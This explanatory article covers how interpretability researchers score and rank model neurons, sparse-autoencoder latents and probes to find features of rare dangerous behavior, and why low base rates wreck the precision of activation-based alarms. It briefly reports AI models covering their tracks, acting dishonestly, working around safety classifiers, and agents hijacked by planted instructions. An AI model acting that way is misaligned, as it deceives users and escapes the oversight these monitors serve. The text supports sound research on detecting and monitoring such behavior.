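# Choosing a selectivity score when searching model internals for features of rare dangerous behavior

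## What does it mean to search a model for features of a rare behavior?

Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a neural network as it processes text, often look for internal quantities that rise when a language model does one particular thing, such as deceiving its user or sabotaging a task, and stay low the rest of the time. They give each candidate quantity a selectivity score, which measures how well it separates examples of the behavior from everything else, then rank the candidates and closely examine the few at the top. Researchers use several such scores, which do not always rank the same candidates first. When the behavior is very rare, the choice of score can determine which candidates they examine.

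### Neurons, latents and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer it holds a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. The main list, to which each layer adds its output, is called the residual stream. A neuron is a single number inside a layer, computed by applying a simple nonlinear function to a weighted sum of the layer's input.

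In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) define a feature as a property of the input that most people would recognize, such as being in French or being Python code, and a monosemantic neuron as one that activates for exactly one feature. They looked for more than 100 features in seven models and found some neurons that seemed monosemantic, mostly in the middle layers. Many others, especially in the early layers, were polysemantic, meaning that each responded to a large collection of unrelated phrases.

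Superposition is the usual explanation for why a single neuron is hard to interpret on its own. A model has more features to represent than it has neurons, so it represents n features in d < n dimensions. Each feature gets a direction, which is a fixed pattern across many neurons, and the directions are nearly perpendicular. Each neuron therefore takes part in many directions at once.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo the packing. It is a second, simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Take x to be the activations for one token, a vector with d entries. The SAE's encoder turns x into F new numbers, with F much larger than d:

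f_i(x) = ReLU(w_i · x + b_i)

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The decoder then rebuilds x as closely as it can from F fixed directions v_i, each multiplied by its number:

x̂ = b + Σ f_i(x) v_i

Training minimizes the squared error between x and x̂ plus a penalty on the size of the f_i, and the penalty drives most of the f_i to zero on any given token. Each f_i is a latent, and together the latents make up the SAE's dictionary. Many papers call latents "features", which is a little premature, because a latent is a number and researchers still have to check whether it tracks any property that a person would recognize.

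SAE dictionaries are large. Google's *Gemma Scope 2*, an open collection of SAEs for the company's Gemma 3 models, offers dictionaries of about 16,000, 64,000, 256,000 and 1 million latents, and Google generally recommends 64,000 or 256,000. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on a middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 latents. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token. About 2% of the latents in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest were dead, meaning that they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. The largest still had nearly 12 million live latents, all from one layer. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, trained SAEs on all layers and sub-layers of two models, which multiplies the number of latents.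 For example, three dictionaries of 16,384 latents in each of 30 layers contain almost 1.5 million latents in total.

The same search can be applied to neurons, latents and fixed directions in activation space, all of which are called "units" here. A search chooses among existing units, whereas a linear probe is a classifier that computes a weighted sum of many activations, with weights fitted to labeled examples. The best-studied linear probes use the residual stream at one layer and one token. The sparse probes of Gurnee and colleagues may use at most k neurons, so training one also involves choosing among units. With k = 1, it amounts to finding the best single neuron.

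### The search, step by step

The search begins with transcripts, each a record of one conversation or one run of an AI agent. Researchers label a transcript positive if it shows the behavior and negative if it does not. The negatives matter as much as the positives. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of looking for a neuron that responds to politicians. If every example is a person's name, researchers cannot tell a neuron for politicians from one for politics in general, and if the negatives are random tokens, they cannot tell it from a neuron for people. Templeton and colleagues caution that knowing about lies differs from lying, so a sensible set of negatives for deception includes honest transcripts about lying.

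Next the researchers run the model over every transcript and record each unit's activation at each token. A 2,000-token transcript has 2,000 activations per unit but only one label, so the researchers have to reduce the activations to a single number. They commonly use the mean or the maximum, which can rank transcripts differently. Suppose a latent's activation is 8 on the five tokens where a model writes a false report, and zero elsewhere. Its maximum is 8 and its mean is 0.02. In an honest transcript of the same length, the activation is 0.5 on 200 scattered tokens and zero elsewhere, so its maximum is 0.5 and its mean is 0.05. The deceptive transcript therefore scores much higher than the honest one on the maximum but lower on the mean.

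The maximum is sensitive to length. More tokens give more chances of one stray high value, so a unit can look selective merely because the positive examples are longer. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports a length problem with probes meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks among the prompts to Gemini, Google's language model. Existing designs trained on short prompts worked poorly on long ones. The design selected in the paper takes a weighted average within every window of ten tokens and keeps the highest average. Reducing a text's activations to a single number still discards detail, though. For example, a neuron for French nouns and a neuron for French verbs look alike when their activations are averaged over a whole French document.

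Once each unit has one number per transcript, researchers use those numbers to compute a score for the unit. Gurnee and colleagues list mutual information and the difference between the two class means among the usual scoring rules. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark for SAEs, pick latents by comparing mean activations on positives and negatives. AUROC, average precision and d-prime are alternative scores. The researchers then sort the units by score. If they read only the top 20 of a million, they see 0.002% of the list and exclude the rest on score alone.

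Inspection mostly means reading the text on which a unit is most active. Templeton and colleagues printed excerpts from the top 20 inputs for each latent they discussed, and had a language model grade how well about 1,000 activating passages per latent fitted the proposed description. Text that strongly activated a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge nearly always referred to the bridge, while text that weakly activated it extended to other San Francisco landmarks. The team found it harder to measure whether a latent is active whenever its concept is present. Reading top examples cannot show this, because they never include the cases a unit misses.

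The last step is to check the results on held-out data, which are labeled examples that were not used in the search. This is needed because a unit that ranks first on one dataset does so partly by chance. Kramár and colleagues used separate prompts for training, setting thresholds and testing. They also tested on different kinds of prompts, because a monitor in use will receive inputs unlike those its builders had.

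### Flags against labels

A unit's activation varies by degree, so turning it into a yes-or-no decision requires a threshold. Every transcript above the threshold gets a flag, and a two-by-two table compares the flags with the true labels. The counts below are for an invented latent and 10,000 transcripts.

| | Positive | Negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 198 | 278 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,702 | 9,722 |
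| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

In this table, recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of positives that the threshold flags, which is 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of negatives that it flags, which is 198 of 9,900, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged transcripts that are positives, which is 80 of 278, or about 29%. The base rate, written π, is the share of positives in all the data, which is 1%.

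Precision and recall can also indicate what a unit responds to. Gurnee and colleagues interpret high recall with low precision as a sign that a neuron is polysemantic, or that the model represents a broader feature than the one they were looking for. High precision with low recall suggests a narrower feature, such as French nouns when the search was for French.

Moving the threshold changes recall, precision and the false positive rate, but not the base rate, which depends only on the data. Researchers usually choose the base rate in the data they study. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) released 163,016 transcripts for training detectors of falsehoods, with exactly half of them positive (π = 1/2). A set like this, with positives far more common than in ordinary use, is called an enriched set.

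### Why dangerous behavior is a hard target

Real cases of an AI model covering its tracks are too rare to fill half a dataset. In its April 2026 alignment assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic put the rate of clear cover-ups by earlier versions below one in a million transcripts of its coding agent, and found no clear case for the final version. Clearly dishonest acts occurred in fewer than 0.0002% of completions. At a rate of one in a million, a researcher would need 100 million transcripts to get 100 real positives, and a reliable way to recognize them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, reports unwanted actions, such as working around safety classifiers, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and no instance of overtly malicious action or long-horizon strategic deception.

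Researchers therefore stage the behavior, since models rarely deceive spontaneously, as Hollinsworth and colleagues note. They built 76% of their rows by adding follow-up questions such as "Did you answer accurately?" to existing datasets, with true replies in some rows and false replies in others. Another 18% come from deception games, instructions or pressure to lie, and conversations in which the assistant had already behaved disreputably. They describe the result as largely artificial. For nearly all the models they tested, another author had written every line, so the activations come from a model processing someone else's lie.

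Researchers can instead train a model to misbehave, but Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, doubt that this helps much. A model that misbehaves whenever a trigger phrase appears may be deceiving strategically or may have learned a reflex, and a unit that tracks the reflex might not respond to strategic deception.

The labels themselves are open to dispute. Smith and colleagues used a scenario from MASK, a benchmark of model honesty, in which the model plays an agent guarding a secret facility and the President asks about a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, which is dishonest under MASK's rules, but it added stage directions ("I snap to attention"), so the response looks more like fiction than an attempt to deceive. When they told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it kept to this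 so firmly that they thought its belief had changed, in which case its false claim to be Qwen was honest.

Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid part of the trouble by counting as positives only statements that contradict something already established in the conversation, so the transcript alone determines the label. Using another model's judgment as the reference, they estimate that 0.74% of their labels are wrong. That error rate is good for a balanced set but far too high for searching ordinary traffic. A labeler who wrongly marked 0.74% of honest transcripts would produce 7,400 false positives per million, compared with less than one clear cover-up at Anthropic's rate. Smith and colleagues add that even "falsehood" depends on what a model believes, and that role-play complicates it as much as it complicates deception.

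### A unit to study and a unit to run as an alarm

People search for selective units for two reasons. One is to find something worth studying. When Anthropic examined the cover-ups by early versions of Claude Mythos Preview, it found that latents associated with concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active alongside the relevant reasoning, including where the model's written text left its intent ambiguous. A unit that misses some cases is still useful for this purpose if it tracks something real. A false lead takes up some of an analyst's time.

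The other aim is an alarm that runs while the model is in use. Kramár and colleagues, whose findings informed probes now deployed in Gemini, set a threshold above which the system can step in instead of continuing its reply. *Undercurrent* (2026) describes software that lets a probe on live traffic stop a request before the next token. Often the alarm only selects interactions for further review. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) notes the practice of using probes that need little compute to choose which interactions get more intensive review. Kramár and colleagues found that sending the prompts the probe was uncertain about, about 8% of the total, to a full language model gave fewer errors than using the probe alone. These alarms are trained probes rather than single latents, and they detect misuse by people rather than misconduct by the model. A single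 latent used as an alarm would still have to work at the base rate of real traffic, with a threshold fixed in advance, and each false flag would waste a reviewer's time or frustrate a user.

Different aims favor different units. Suppose again that 100 of 10,000 transcripts are positive. A narrow latent is active on 40 of the positives and no negatives. It may well correspond to one particular way of hiding a mistake, which makes it excellent to study, but an alarm built on it would miss 60 positives. A broad latent is active on 95 positives and 990 negatives. It might track something as general as talk of permissions, but using it as a filter would cut the reviewers' reading from 10,000 transcripts to 1,085 and lose only five positives. The common scores differ in which of the two latents they rank higher.

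## What do AUROC, average precision, d-prime and mutual information measure?

All four scores reduce a list of labeled activations to one number, but they discard different information. We can work out each score by hand on an invented example of ten transcripts. The example lists one latent's activations from highest to lowest, with + for a positive and − for a negative.

| Activation | 8 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
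|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | + | + | − | + | − | + | − | − | − | − |

The n₁ = 4 positives have activations 8, 5, 3 and 0, with a mean of 4. The n₀ = 6 negatives have activations 4, 2, 0, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 1. The base rate π is 0.4. Half of the activations are zero, but real latents are zero far more often.

### AUROC: how often a positive beats a negative

AUROC compares every positive with every negative. A pair counts 1 if the positive has the higher activation, ½ if the two are equal and 0 otherwise. *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* (2019) gives the formula in terms of such pairs:

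AUROC = (pairs won + ½ × pairs tied) / (n₁n₀)

The toy list has 4 × 6 = 24 pairs of one positive and one negative. The positives at 8 and 5 are each higher than all six negatives, for 6 points each. The positive at 3 is higher than every negative except the 4, for 5 points. The positive at 0 is lower than the 4 and the 2 and ties with the four silent negatives, for 4 × 0.5 = 2 points. AUROC is therefore (6 + 6 + 5 + 2)/24 = 19/24, or about 0.79. A unit with no relation to the label scores 0.5 on average, and perfect separation scores 1.

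AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold falls from the highest activation to the lowest. Both rates rise from 0 to 1. On the toy list, the curve ends in a straight, sloping line because all five silent transcripts cross the threshold together. The area under that line gives the tied pairs their half points.

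The count of 19 is also the Mann-Whitney U statistic, which statisticians have long used to test whether one group tends to have higher values than another. We can compute U without comparing every pair by ranking all ten activations from lowest to highest, giving tied values their average rank. The five zeros share ranks 1 to 5 and get 3 each, and the positives have ranks 10, 9, 7 and 3, which sum to 29. Subtracting the smallest sum that four ranks could have, 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10, leaves U = 19. Dividing U by n₁n₀ gives AUROC. Ranking saves time in a large search. With 100 positives and 9,900 negatives, a computer only has to sort 10,000 numbers per unit instead of comparing 990,000 pairs.

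*Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (Beattie, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) uses U directly to find latents of an image model that distinguish butterfly subspecies. It takes each latent's maximum activation over an image and ranks the latents by 2 × |U/(n₁n₂) − 0.5|, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of images of the two subspecies. This is AUROC rescaled so that chance is 0 and perfect separation is 1. The absolute value removes the direction, which suits this comparison because neither subspecies is the positive class. Direction matters in a search for deception, because an AUROC below 0.5 means that the unit is more active on honest transcripts. Reversing the unit's sign turns an AUROC of 0.2 into 0.8.

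Ties have a large effect on the scores of sparse latents. Suppose a latent is either on or off, with one fixed activation when it is on. A positive then beats a negative only when the latent is on for the positive and off for the negative, and the pair ties when the latent is in the same state for both. Muschelli (2019), in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, adds up the cases and gets half the sum of recall and the true negative rate, which is the same as

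AUROC = 0.5 + 0.5 × (recall − false positive rate)

Setting every nonzero activation on the toy list to 1 gives a recall of 3/4 and a false positive rate of 2/6, so AUROC falls from 0.79 to 0.71. The lost 0.08 came from the order of the activations among the five transcripts where the latent is on.

Graded activations cannot raise AUROC much if the latent is inactive on most positives. A positive on which the latent is inactive can at best tie with a negative, and a tie counts as half a correct ranking. If the latent is active on a share r of the positives (its recall), its AUROC is therefore at most r + ½(1 − r), or (1 + r)/2. A latent that is active on 10% of positives cannot have an AUROC above 0.55, even if it is never active on a negative. To reach 0.9, it must be active on at least 80% of the positives.

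Muschelli objects to giving ties half points. An on/off predictor has only one usable threshold, so the straight lines on its ROC curve pass through combinations of recall and false positive rate that it cannot achieve. He prefers to draw the curve in steps, which gives ties no credit and makes the area equal to recall × true negative rate. For one example table, this lowers the score from 0.604 to 0.364, and two commands in the statistics package Stata reported these two different values. His objection is fair for judging one medical test, but the strict rule works badly for ranking latents. A latent active on a random half of all transcripts would score 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, while a latent active on 20% of positives and no negatives would score only 0.20. With half points they score 0.5 and 0.6, which puts the informative latent first.

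### Average precision: how clean the top of the list is

Average precision also uses only the order of the activations, but it takes the point of view of someone reading down the list. At each positive, the reader stops and calculates what share of the transcripts so far were positives. AP is the mean of those shares. Su, Yuan and Zhu (2013), in *Threshold-free Evaluation of Medical Tests for Classification and Prediction*, write it as a sum over the K distinct activation values, from highest to lowest:

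AP = Σ precision_k × (recall_k − recall_{k−1})

Here precision_k and recall_k are the precision and recall from flagging every transcript at or above the k-th highest activation. Activation values that add no new positives contribute nothing to AP, since recall does not change. On the toy list, precision is 1/1 at an activation of 8, 2/2 at 5 and 3/4 at 3. The last positive has an activation of 0, so flagging it means flagging all ten transcripts, which gives a precision of 4/10. Each positive raises recall by ¼, so AP = (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0.4)/4, or about 0.79.

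AP is close to AUROC on this list by coincidence, and changing one value separates them. Suppose the negative at 4 had an activation of 40 instead, which puts it at the top. It now ranks above two more positives, so AUROC drops from 19/24 to 17/24, or 0.71. AP drops much further, to 0.58, because precision falls from 1 to 1/2 at the first positive and from 1 to 2/3 at the second. AUROC scores each positive by how many negatives rank below it, while AP gives a positive more credit when a smaller share of the examples above it are negatives.

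Su and colleagues express this emphasis in a formula. They model a list in which precision holds steady at β down to some rank, after which positives turn up at a lower steady rate. Rescaling both scores so that chance is 0 and perfection is 1, they find that

(AP − π)/(1 − π) ≈ β × (2 × AUROC − 1)

Two units with the same AUROC can therefore have quite different APs, and the one with fewer negatives among its highest-scoring examples gets the higher AP. In simulations with bell-shaped scores for 500 subjects, the approximation still seemed useful outside the simple model.

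The chance level of AP is about the base rate, π, because when the ranking is unrelated to the labels, the share of positives above any point is about π. An AP of 0.3 is worse than chance on the toy list but excellent where one transcript in a thousand is positive. In small samples, chance is somewhat higher than π because a positive that lands near the top by luck raises AP a lot. The average AP over all orderings of four positives and six negatives without ties is 0.53, compared with a base rate of 0.40. With 100 positives among 10,000 transcripts, the average is 0.0109, close to the base rate of 0.01.

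Software differs in how it treats ties at zero. The step sum above handles the five silent transcripts as one block, so that the order in which the file happens to list them has no effect. If a program instead broke the tie by file order, the silent positive could come anywhere from sixth to tenth, and AP could be anything from 0.79 to 0.85. For an on/off latent the step sum has two terms:

AP = recall × precision + (1 − recall) × π

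Each positive on which the latent does not fire contributes only the base rate to the average. The invented latent from the earlier two-by-two table flagged 80 of 100 positives and 198 of 9,900 negatives. Treated as an on/off unit, it has an AP of 0.8 × 0.288 + 0.2 × 0.01, or about 0.23.

Some programs instead connect the points of the precision-recall curve with straight lines and measure the area under it. If the curve starts at a precision of 1, as some of these programs assume, the same latent scores about 0.54. The data don't support the extra area, because the latent's precision is nowhere near 1 at any threshold. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values*, tested ten popular tools on a predictor of this kind, which assigned each blood cell either to a certain type or not. The tools returned six different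 areas, from 0.416 to 0.684. The step sum generally gave the lowest values and straight lines the highest, and Chen and colleagues advise against straight lines. In a search over an SAE dictionary, straight lines would most distort the ranking of sparse latents against dense ones, because they inflate the scores of units with few distinct values.

### d-prime: the gap between the means, in standard deviations

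The other two scores do not depend on the order alone. One of the simplest is the difference between a unit's mean activations on positives and negatives, which Gurnee and colleagues used as a first filter on neurons. On the toy list it is 4 − 1 = 3. The trouble is that some units have larger activations than others across the board, so a gap of 3 may be large for one and trivial for another. Dividing by a standard deviation σ, a measure of how widely activations spread around their mean, puts all units on one scale:

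d′ = (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the means on positives and negatives. The measure comes from signal detection theory, which radar researchers developed and psychologists adopted to study perception. On each trial, an observer receives evidence drawn from one distribution if a signal is present and from another if there is only noise. The observer answers "yes" when the evidence exceeds a criterion. d′ measures the distance between the two distributions, which does not depend on where the observer sets the criterion. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) applies this framework to language models. Neuroscientists also use d′ for single cells. *Modulation of metastable ensemble dynamics explains the inverted-U relationship* (2024) scores cells in auditory cortex by how well their responses separate two stimuli, which is the same calculation as scoring one latent on two kinds of transcript.

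If the activations on positives and negatives both follow bell curves with the same standard deviation, d′ determines AUROC. Draw a random positive and a random negative and subtract. The difference also follows a bell curve, with mean μ₁ − μ₀ and standard deviation √2 × σ. AUROC is the probability that the difference is above zero, which gives

AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. A d′ of 1 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.76, a d′ of 2 to 0.92 and a d′ of 3 to 0.98.

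Real data rarely have equal spreads, so researchers must decide which standard deviation to use. One choice gives the two classes equal weight and averages their variances (the squared standard deviations) s₁² and s₀²:

σ = √((s₁² + s₀²)/2)

On the toy list, the squared deviations from the mean sum to 34 for the positives and 14 for the negatives. The variances are 34/3 ≈ 11.3 and 14/5 = 2.8, so σ is 2.66 and d′ is 3/2.66, or 1.13. The formula linking this version of d′ to AUROC holds for any two bell curves, even if their spreads differ. *Methods to integrate multinormals and compute classification measures* (2020) describes that link as the original argument for this version, but argues that it understates how well an ideal observer could tell two bell curves apart. The shortfall can reach nearly 30% even when the means are far apart. When the means are equal and only the spreads differ,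 d′ is zero although the classes remain partly distinguishable.

The second choice, Cohen's d, weights each class by its number of examples:

σ = √(((n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₀ − 1)s₀²)/(n₁ + n₀ − 2))

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used this version to rank SAE latents by how well they separated reasoning text from other text. The paper took each latent's maximum over tokens and kept the top 100 latents. Repeating the analysis with AUROC gave consistent results. On the toy list, σ is √(48/8) = 2.45 and d is 1.22, close to the 1.13 above. The two versions are identical when there are equal numbers of positives and negatives.

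The equally weighted d′ and Cohen's d differ when positives are rare, because the negatives then supply nearly all of the pooled variance used in Cohen's d. If the toy list kept the same means and variances but had a thousand negatives for every positive, the equally weighted d′ would still be 1.13, while Cohen's d would rise to 1.79. If a paper reports "d′" or "effect size" without saying which σ it used, readers can't compare its scores with those in other papers.

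Extreme activations can also push the two versions in opposite directions. If the toy list's top activation increases from 8 to 80, AUROC and AP stay the same because that positive already ranked first. The mean gap grows from 3 to 21, but the positives' standard deviation grows by a larger factor, so the equally weighted d′ falls from 1.13 to 0.77. Cohen's d with a thousand negatives per positive barely depends on the positives' spread, so it rises from 1.79 to about 10. An extreme negative can even reverse the sign of d′. Changing the negative at 4 in the original list to 40 raises the negatives' mean to 7, above the positives' mean of 4, and d′ becomes −0.26, although the list's AUROC is 0.71.

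For the toy list, the bell-curve formula happens to give the actual AUROC, Φ(1.13/√2) = 0.79. It is generally wrong for activations that are mostly zero. A latent with one fixed activation on 20% of positives and zero on everything else has an equally weighted d′ of 0.71, which would imply an AUROC of 0.69, but the on/off formula gives 0.60. The bell-curve formula can also underestimate AUROC. After the change from 8 to 80, it implies 0.71, while the actual AUROC is 0.79. *Automated Perceptually-Motivated Assessment of Photographic Consistency in Paired Clinical Photographs* (2026), which scores how consistently doctors' before-and-after pictures were taken, reports both the AUROC implied by d′ and the one computed from the data. The same comparison takes little compute for a latent, and a wide gap between the two numbers means that the bell-curve reading of its d′ is wrong.

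### Mutual information: how much uncertainty the activation removes

Mutual information starts from the uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at the unit. Information theory measures it by the entropy H(Y) of the label Y, in bits:

H(Y) = −π log₂ π − (1 − π) log₂(1 − π)

Entropy is 1 bit when positives and negatives are equally common and falls toward zero as either becomes rare. MI is the average reduction in entropy from learning the activation X. An equivalent form compares how often each combination of activation and label occurs with how often it would occur if the two were unrelated:

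I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))]

Mutual information is zero only if activation and label are independent, a property noted in *Auditory Stimuli Coding by Postsynaptic Potential and Local Field Potential Features*, which applies the measure to brain recordings. Natural logarithms give the same quantity in units called nats.

For the toy list, H(Y) is 0.97 bits. If we treat the latent as either on or off, it is on for five transcripts, three of them positive, and the entropy within that group is also 0.97 bits. It is off for the other five, one of them positive, and the entropy there is 0.72 bits. The average of the two is 0.85 bits, so MI is 0.97 − 0.85 = 0.12 bits.

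MI can't exceed the label's entropy, which is the total uncertainty there is to remove. That limit is 0.08 bits at a base rate of 1% and about 0.00002 bits at one in a million. Raw MI values are therefore not comparable between datasets with different base rates, though the limit doesn't affect how units rank within one dataset.

MI responds to any kind of dependence between activation and label. Suppose a unit's activation is always 5 on positives, while on negatives it is 0 half of the time and 10 the other half. Its AUROC is 0.5 and its d′ is 0, yet the activation identifies the label perfectly and MI is at its maximum. Ross (2014), in *Mutual Information between Discrete and Continuous Data Sets*, considers this generality one of MI's main advantages. It can also be a drawback when choosing a unit for an alarm, because any single threshold that flags this unit's positives also flags at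 least half of its negatives.

For the same reason, MI doesn't show whether a latent is more active on deceptive or honest transcripts. Swapping all the labels on the toy list changes AUROC from 0.79 to 0.21 and d′ from 1.13 to −1.13, but leaves MI at 0.12 bits. A latent that is active on every honest transcript and silent on every deceptive one gets the maximum MI. Such a latent may well be worth studying, but researchers who rank by MI need a second number, such as the sign of the mean difference, to distinguish it from a latent that is active on deceptive transcripts.

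The other three scores follow from the data by arithmetic. MI requires an estimate of probabilities, and the estimate depends on the method. The simplest method sorts the activations into bins and counts labels in each. The toy list gives very different answers with two bins (off and on), three bins (zero, 2 to 4, and 5 or more) and six bins (one per distinct value):

| Bins | Estimated MI | Average after shuffling the labels |
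|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 bits | 0.09 bits |
| 3 | 0.33 bits | 0.20 bits |
| 6 | 0.61 bits | 0.53 bits |

The last column is the average estimate over all 210 ways of assigning four positive labels to the ten transcripts. Shuffled labels have no relation to the activation, so the true MI is zero, but the averages are all well above zero. With two bins, 110 of the 210 assignments give at least 0.12 bits, so by this measure the toy list is no real evidence of a relationship.

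Small samples bias estimates of mutual information (MI) upward. *Temporal coding of echo spectral shape in the bat auditory cortex* explains why with a neuron that responds at random. Over a few trials, it will by chance respond more to some stimuli than to others, which looks like selectivity. A unit with no relation to the label has a true MI of zero, and MI cannot be negative, so chance can only raise the estimate, whereas it pushes AUROC and d′ up and down about equally.

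Sparse activity makes the bias worse. Sheintuch, Rubin and Ziv (2022), in *Bias-free estimation of information content in temporally sparse neuronal activity*, recorded cells in the mouse hippocampus that respond to the animal's position and were active in under 1% of time bins. They mostly measured information about position per nerve impulse, which is related to MI. One cell with no significant relation to position scored higher than a cell with a clear relation because it was less active. In simulations where the true value was known, subtracting the average score of shuffled data overcorrected, recovering only 86% of the true value with a full 20 minutes of data. A refined version, which estimates from a subsample how much of the shuffled score to subtract, recovered 90% with less than six minutes of data and also worked for MI.

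More careful estimators avoid bins. Ross tested binning on two artificial distributions with 10,000 points each and found that the best number of points per bin was about 100 for one and about 600 for the other, with nothing in the simple statistics of the data to indicate which. Small bins overestimated MI and large ones underestimated it. His alternative looks at each data point's neighbors. Take a transcript and find the k-th closest activation among transcripts with the same label, where k is a small number such as 3. Then count how many transcripts with either label are at least that close, and call the count m. With N transcripts in total and N_y that share the label, the point contributes

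ψ(N) − ψ(N_y) + ψ(k) − ψ(m)

where ψ, the digamma function, is close to a natural logarithm. The contribution is therefore roughly the logarithm of (k/N_y)/(m/N), which measures how much more crowded the neighborhood is with transcripts of the same label than with transcripts in general. Averaging over all points gives MI in nats.

This nearest-neighbor method assumes that activations vary continuously, but a latent is exactly zero on most text. The nearest neighbors of a transcript where the latent is zero are therefore all at distance zero. Gao, Kannan and colleagues (2017) show in *Estimating Mutual Information for Discrete-Continuous Mixtures* that a standard nearest-neighbor estimator for two continuous variables stays biased on such mixtures however much data there is. Their estimator checks whether the k-th neighbor is at distance zero. If it is, the estimator counts all the points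 with the same value, as for a discrete variable. Otherwise it uses neighbors. In their experiments, it did much better than binning or adding a little random noise to separate the ties.

Binning still suits a search over a million latents because it needs only counts. *A statistical framework for neuroimaging data analysis based on mutual information* recommends bins with equal numbers of points for roughly bell-shaped data, since equal-width bins leave the extremes nearly empty. But if a latent's activation is zero on 99% of transcripts, its activations cannot be divided into four equal groups, because all the boundaries would be at zero. It is more sensible to give zero its own bin and divide only the nonzero activations.

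### The scores side by side

The table lists Cohen's d separately, because it depends on the base rate and the equally weighted d′ does not.

| Score | Toy list | Ranks or magnitudes | Depends on base rate | Sensitive to outliers | Gives direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.79 | Ranks | No | No | Yes: below 0.5 is reversed |
| AP | 0.79 | Ranks | Yes: chance level is π | Not to their size, but strongly to negatives ranked at the top | Yes: high only if positives rank first |
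| d′, classes weighted equally | 1.13 | Magnitudes | No | Yes | Yes: by its sign |
| Cohen's d, pooled by counts | 1.22 | Magnitudes | Yes: through σ | Yes | Yes: by its sign |
| MI | 0.12 to 0.61 bits, depending on bins | Neither: how labels are distributed across activation values | Yes: ceiling is H(Y) | Little, unless bins have equal width | No |

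## What does a low base rate do to a good-looking score?

A unit can separate a balanced dataset almost perfectly and still raise more than a hundred false flags for every true one in ordinary traffic. To see why, take N transcripts, of which a share π are positive. A threshold with a recall (true positive rate) of TPR and a false positive rate of FPR raises N·π·TPR true flags and N·(1 − π)·FPR false ones. Dividing the true flags by all flags gives the precision, and N cancels:

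precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR)

A unit whose activations follow two bell curves with d′ = 3 has an AUROC of about 0.98. A threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the negatives' mean flags 1% of negatives. It lies 0.67 standard deviations below the positives' mean, so it flags 75% of positives. On a balanced set of 20,000 transcripts, it produces 7,500 true flags and 100 false ones, for a precision of 98.7%. On a million transcripts with one positive in every 10,000, the same threshold flags 75 of the 100 positives and 9,999 of the 999,900 negatives, so precision drops to 0.7%. A reviewer would read about 134 flagged transcripts for each real case.

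Dividing true flags by false flags gives a form that is easier to use in one's head:

true flags / false flags = π/(1 − π) × TPR/FPR

The unit and its threshold determine only the second factor, TPR/FPR, which is 75 here. If one example in 10,000 is positive, there are 9,999 negatives for each positive, so TPR/FPR has to reach about 10,000 before half of the flags are correct. Anthropic's upper limit on the rate of clear cover-ups by early versions of Claude Mythos Preview is one in a million. At that rate, this threshold would produce about 13,000 false flags for each true one.

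*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) reports one detector's precision on three pools of data, in which 100%, 82% and 10.5% of the cases were positive. Precision was 1.00 in the first pool, 0.91 in the second and 0.183 in the third, where the formula predicted 0.177. Treating the average of the first two, 0.955, as a fixed property of the detector would have badly overestimated precision in the third.

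Most published tests don't reveal the problem. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) reviewed eleven evaluations of detectors that look for AI agents hijacked by planted instructions or behaving anomalously. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and no evaluation varied that share. One detector they tested had an AUROC of 0.879, but when 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision was 0.076, or 12.2 false alerts for each true one. There were 49 clean sessions for each hijacked one, so the detector was only about four times as likely to flag a hijacked session as a clean one. On a balanced set, that ratio would give a precision of about 80%.

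### Which scores move with the base rate

The table shows a binary latent that is on for 75% of positives and 1% of negatives at every base rate.

| Measure | π = 50% | π = 1% | π = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 99% | 43% | 0.7% |
| AUROC | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| d′, classes weighted equally | 2.36 | 2.36 | 2.36 |
| Cohen's d, pooled by counts | 2.36 | 6.85 | 7.43 |
| AP | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.006 |
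| MI | 0.51 bits | 0.038 bits | 0.0004 bits |

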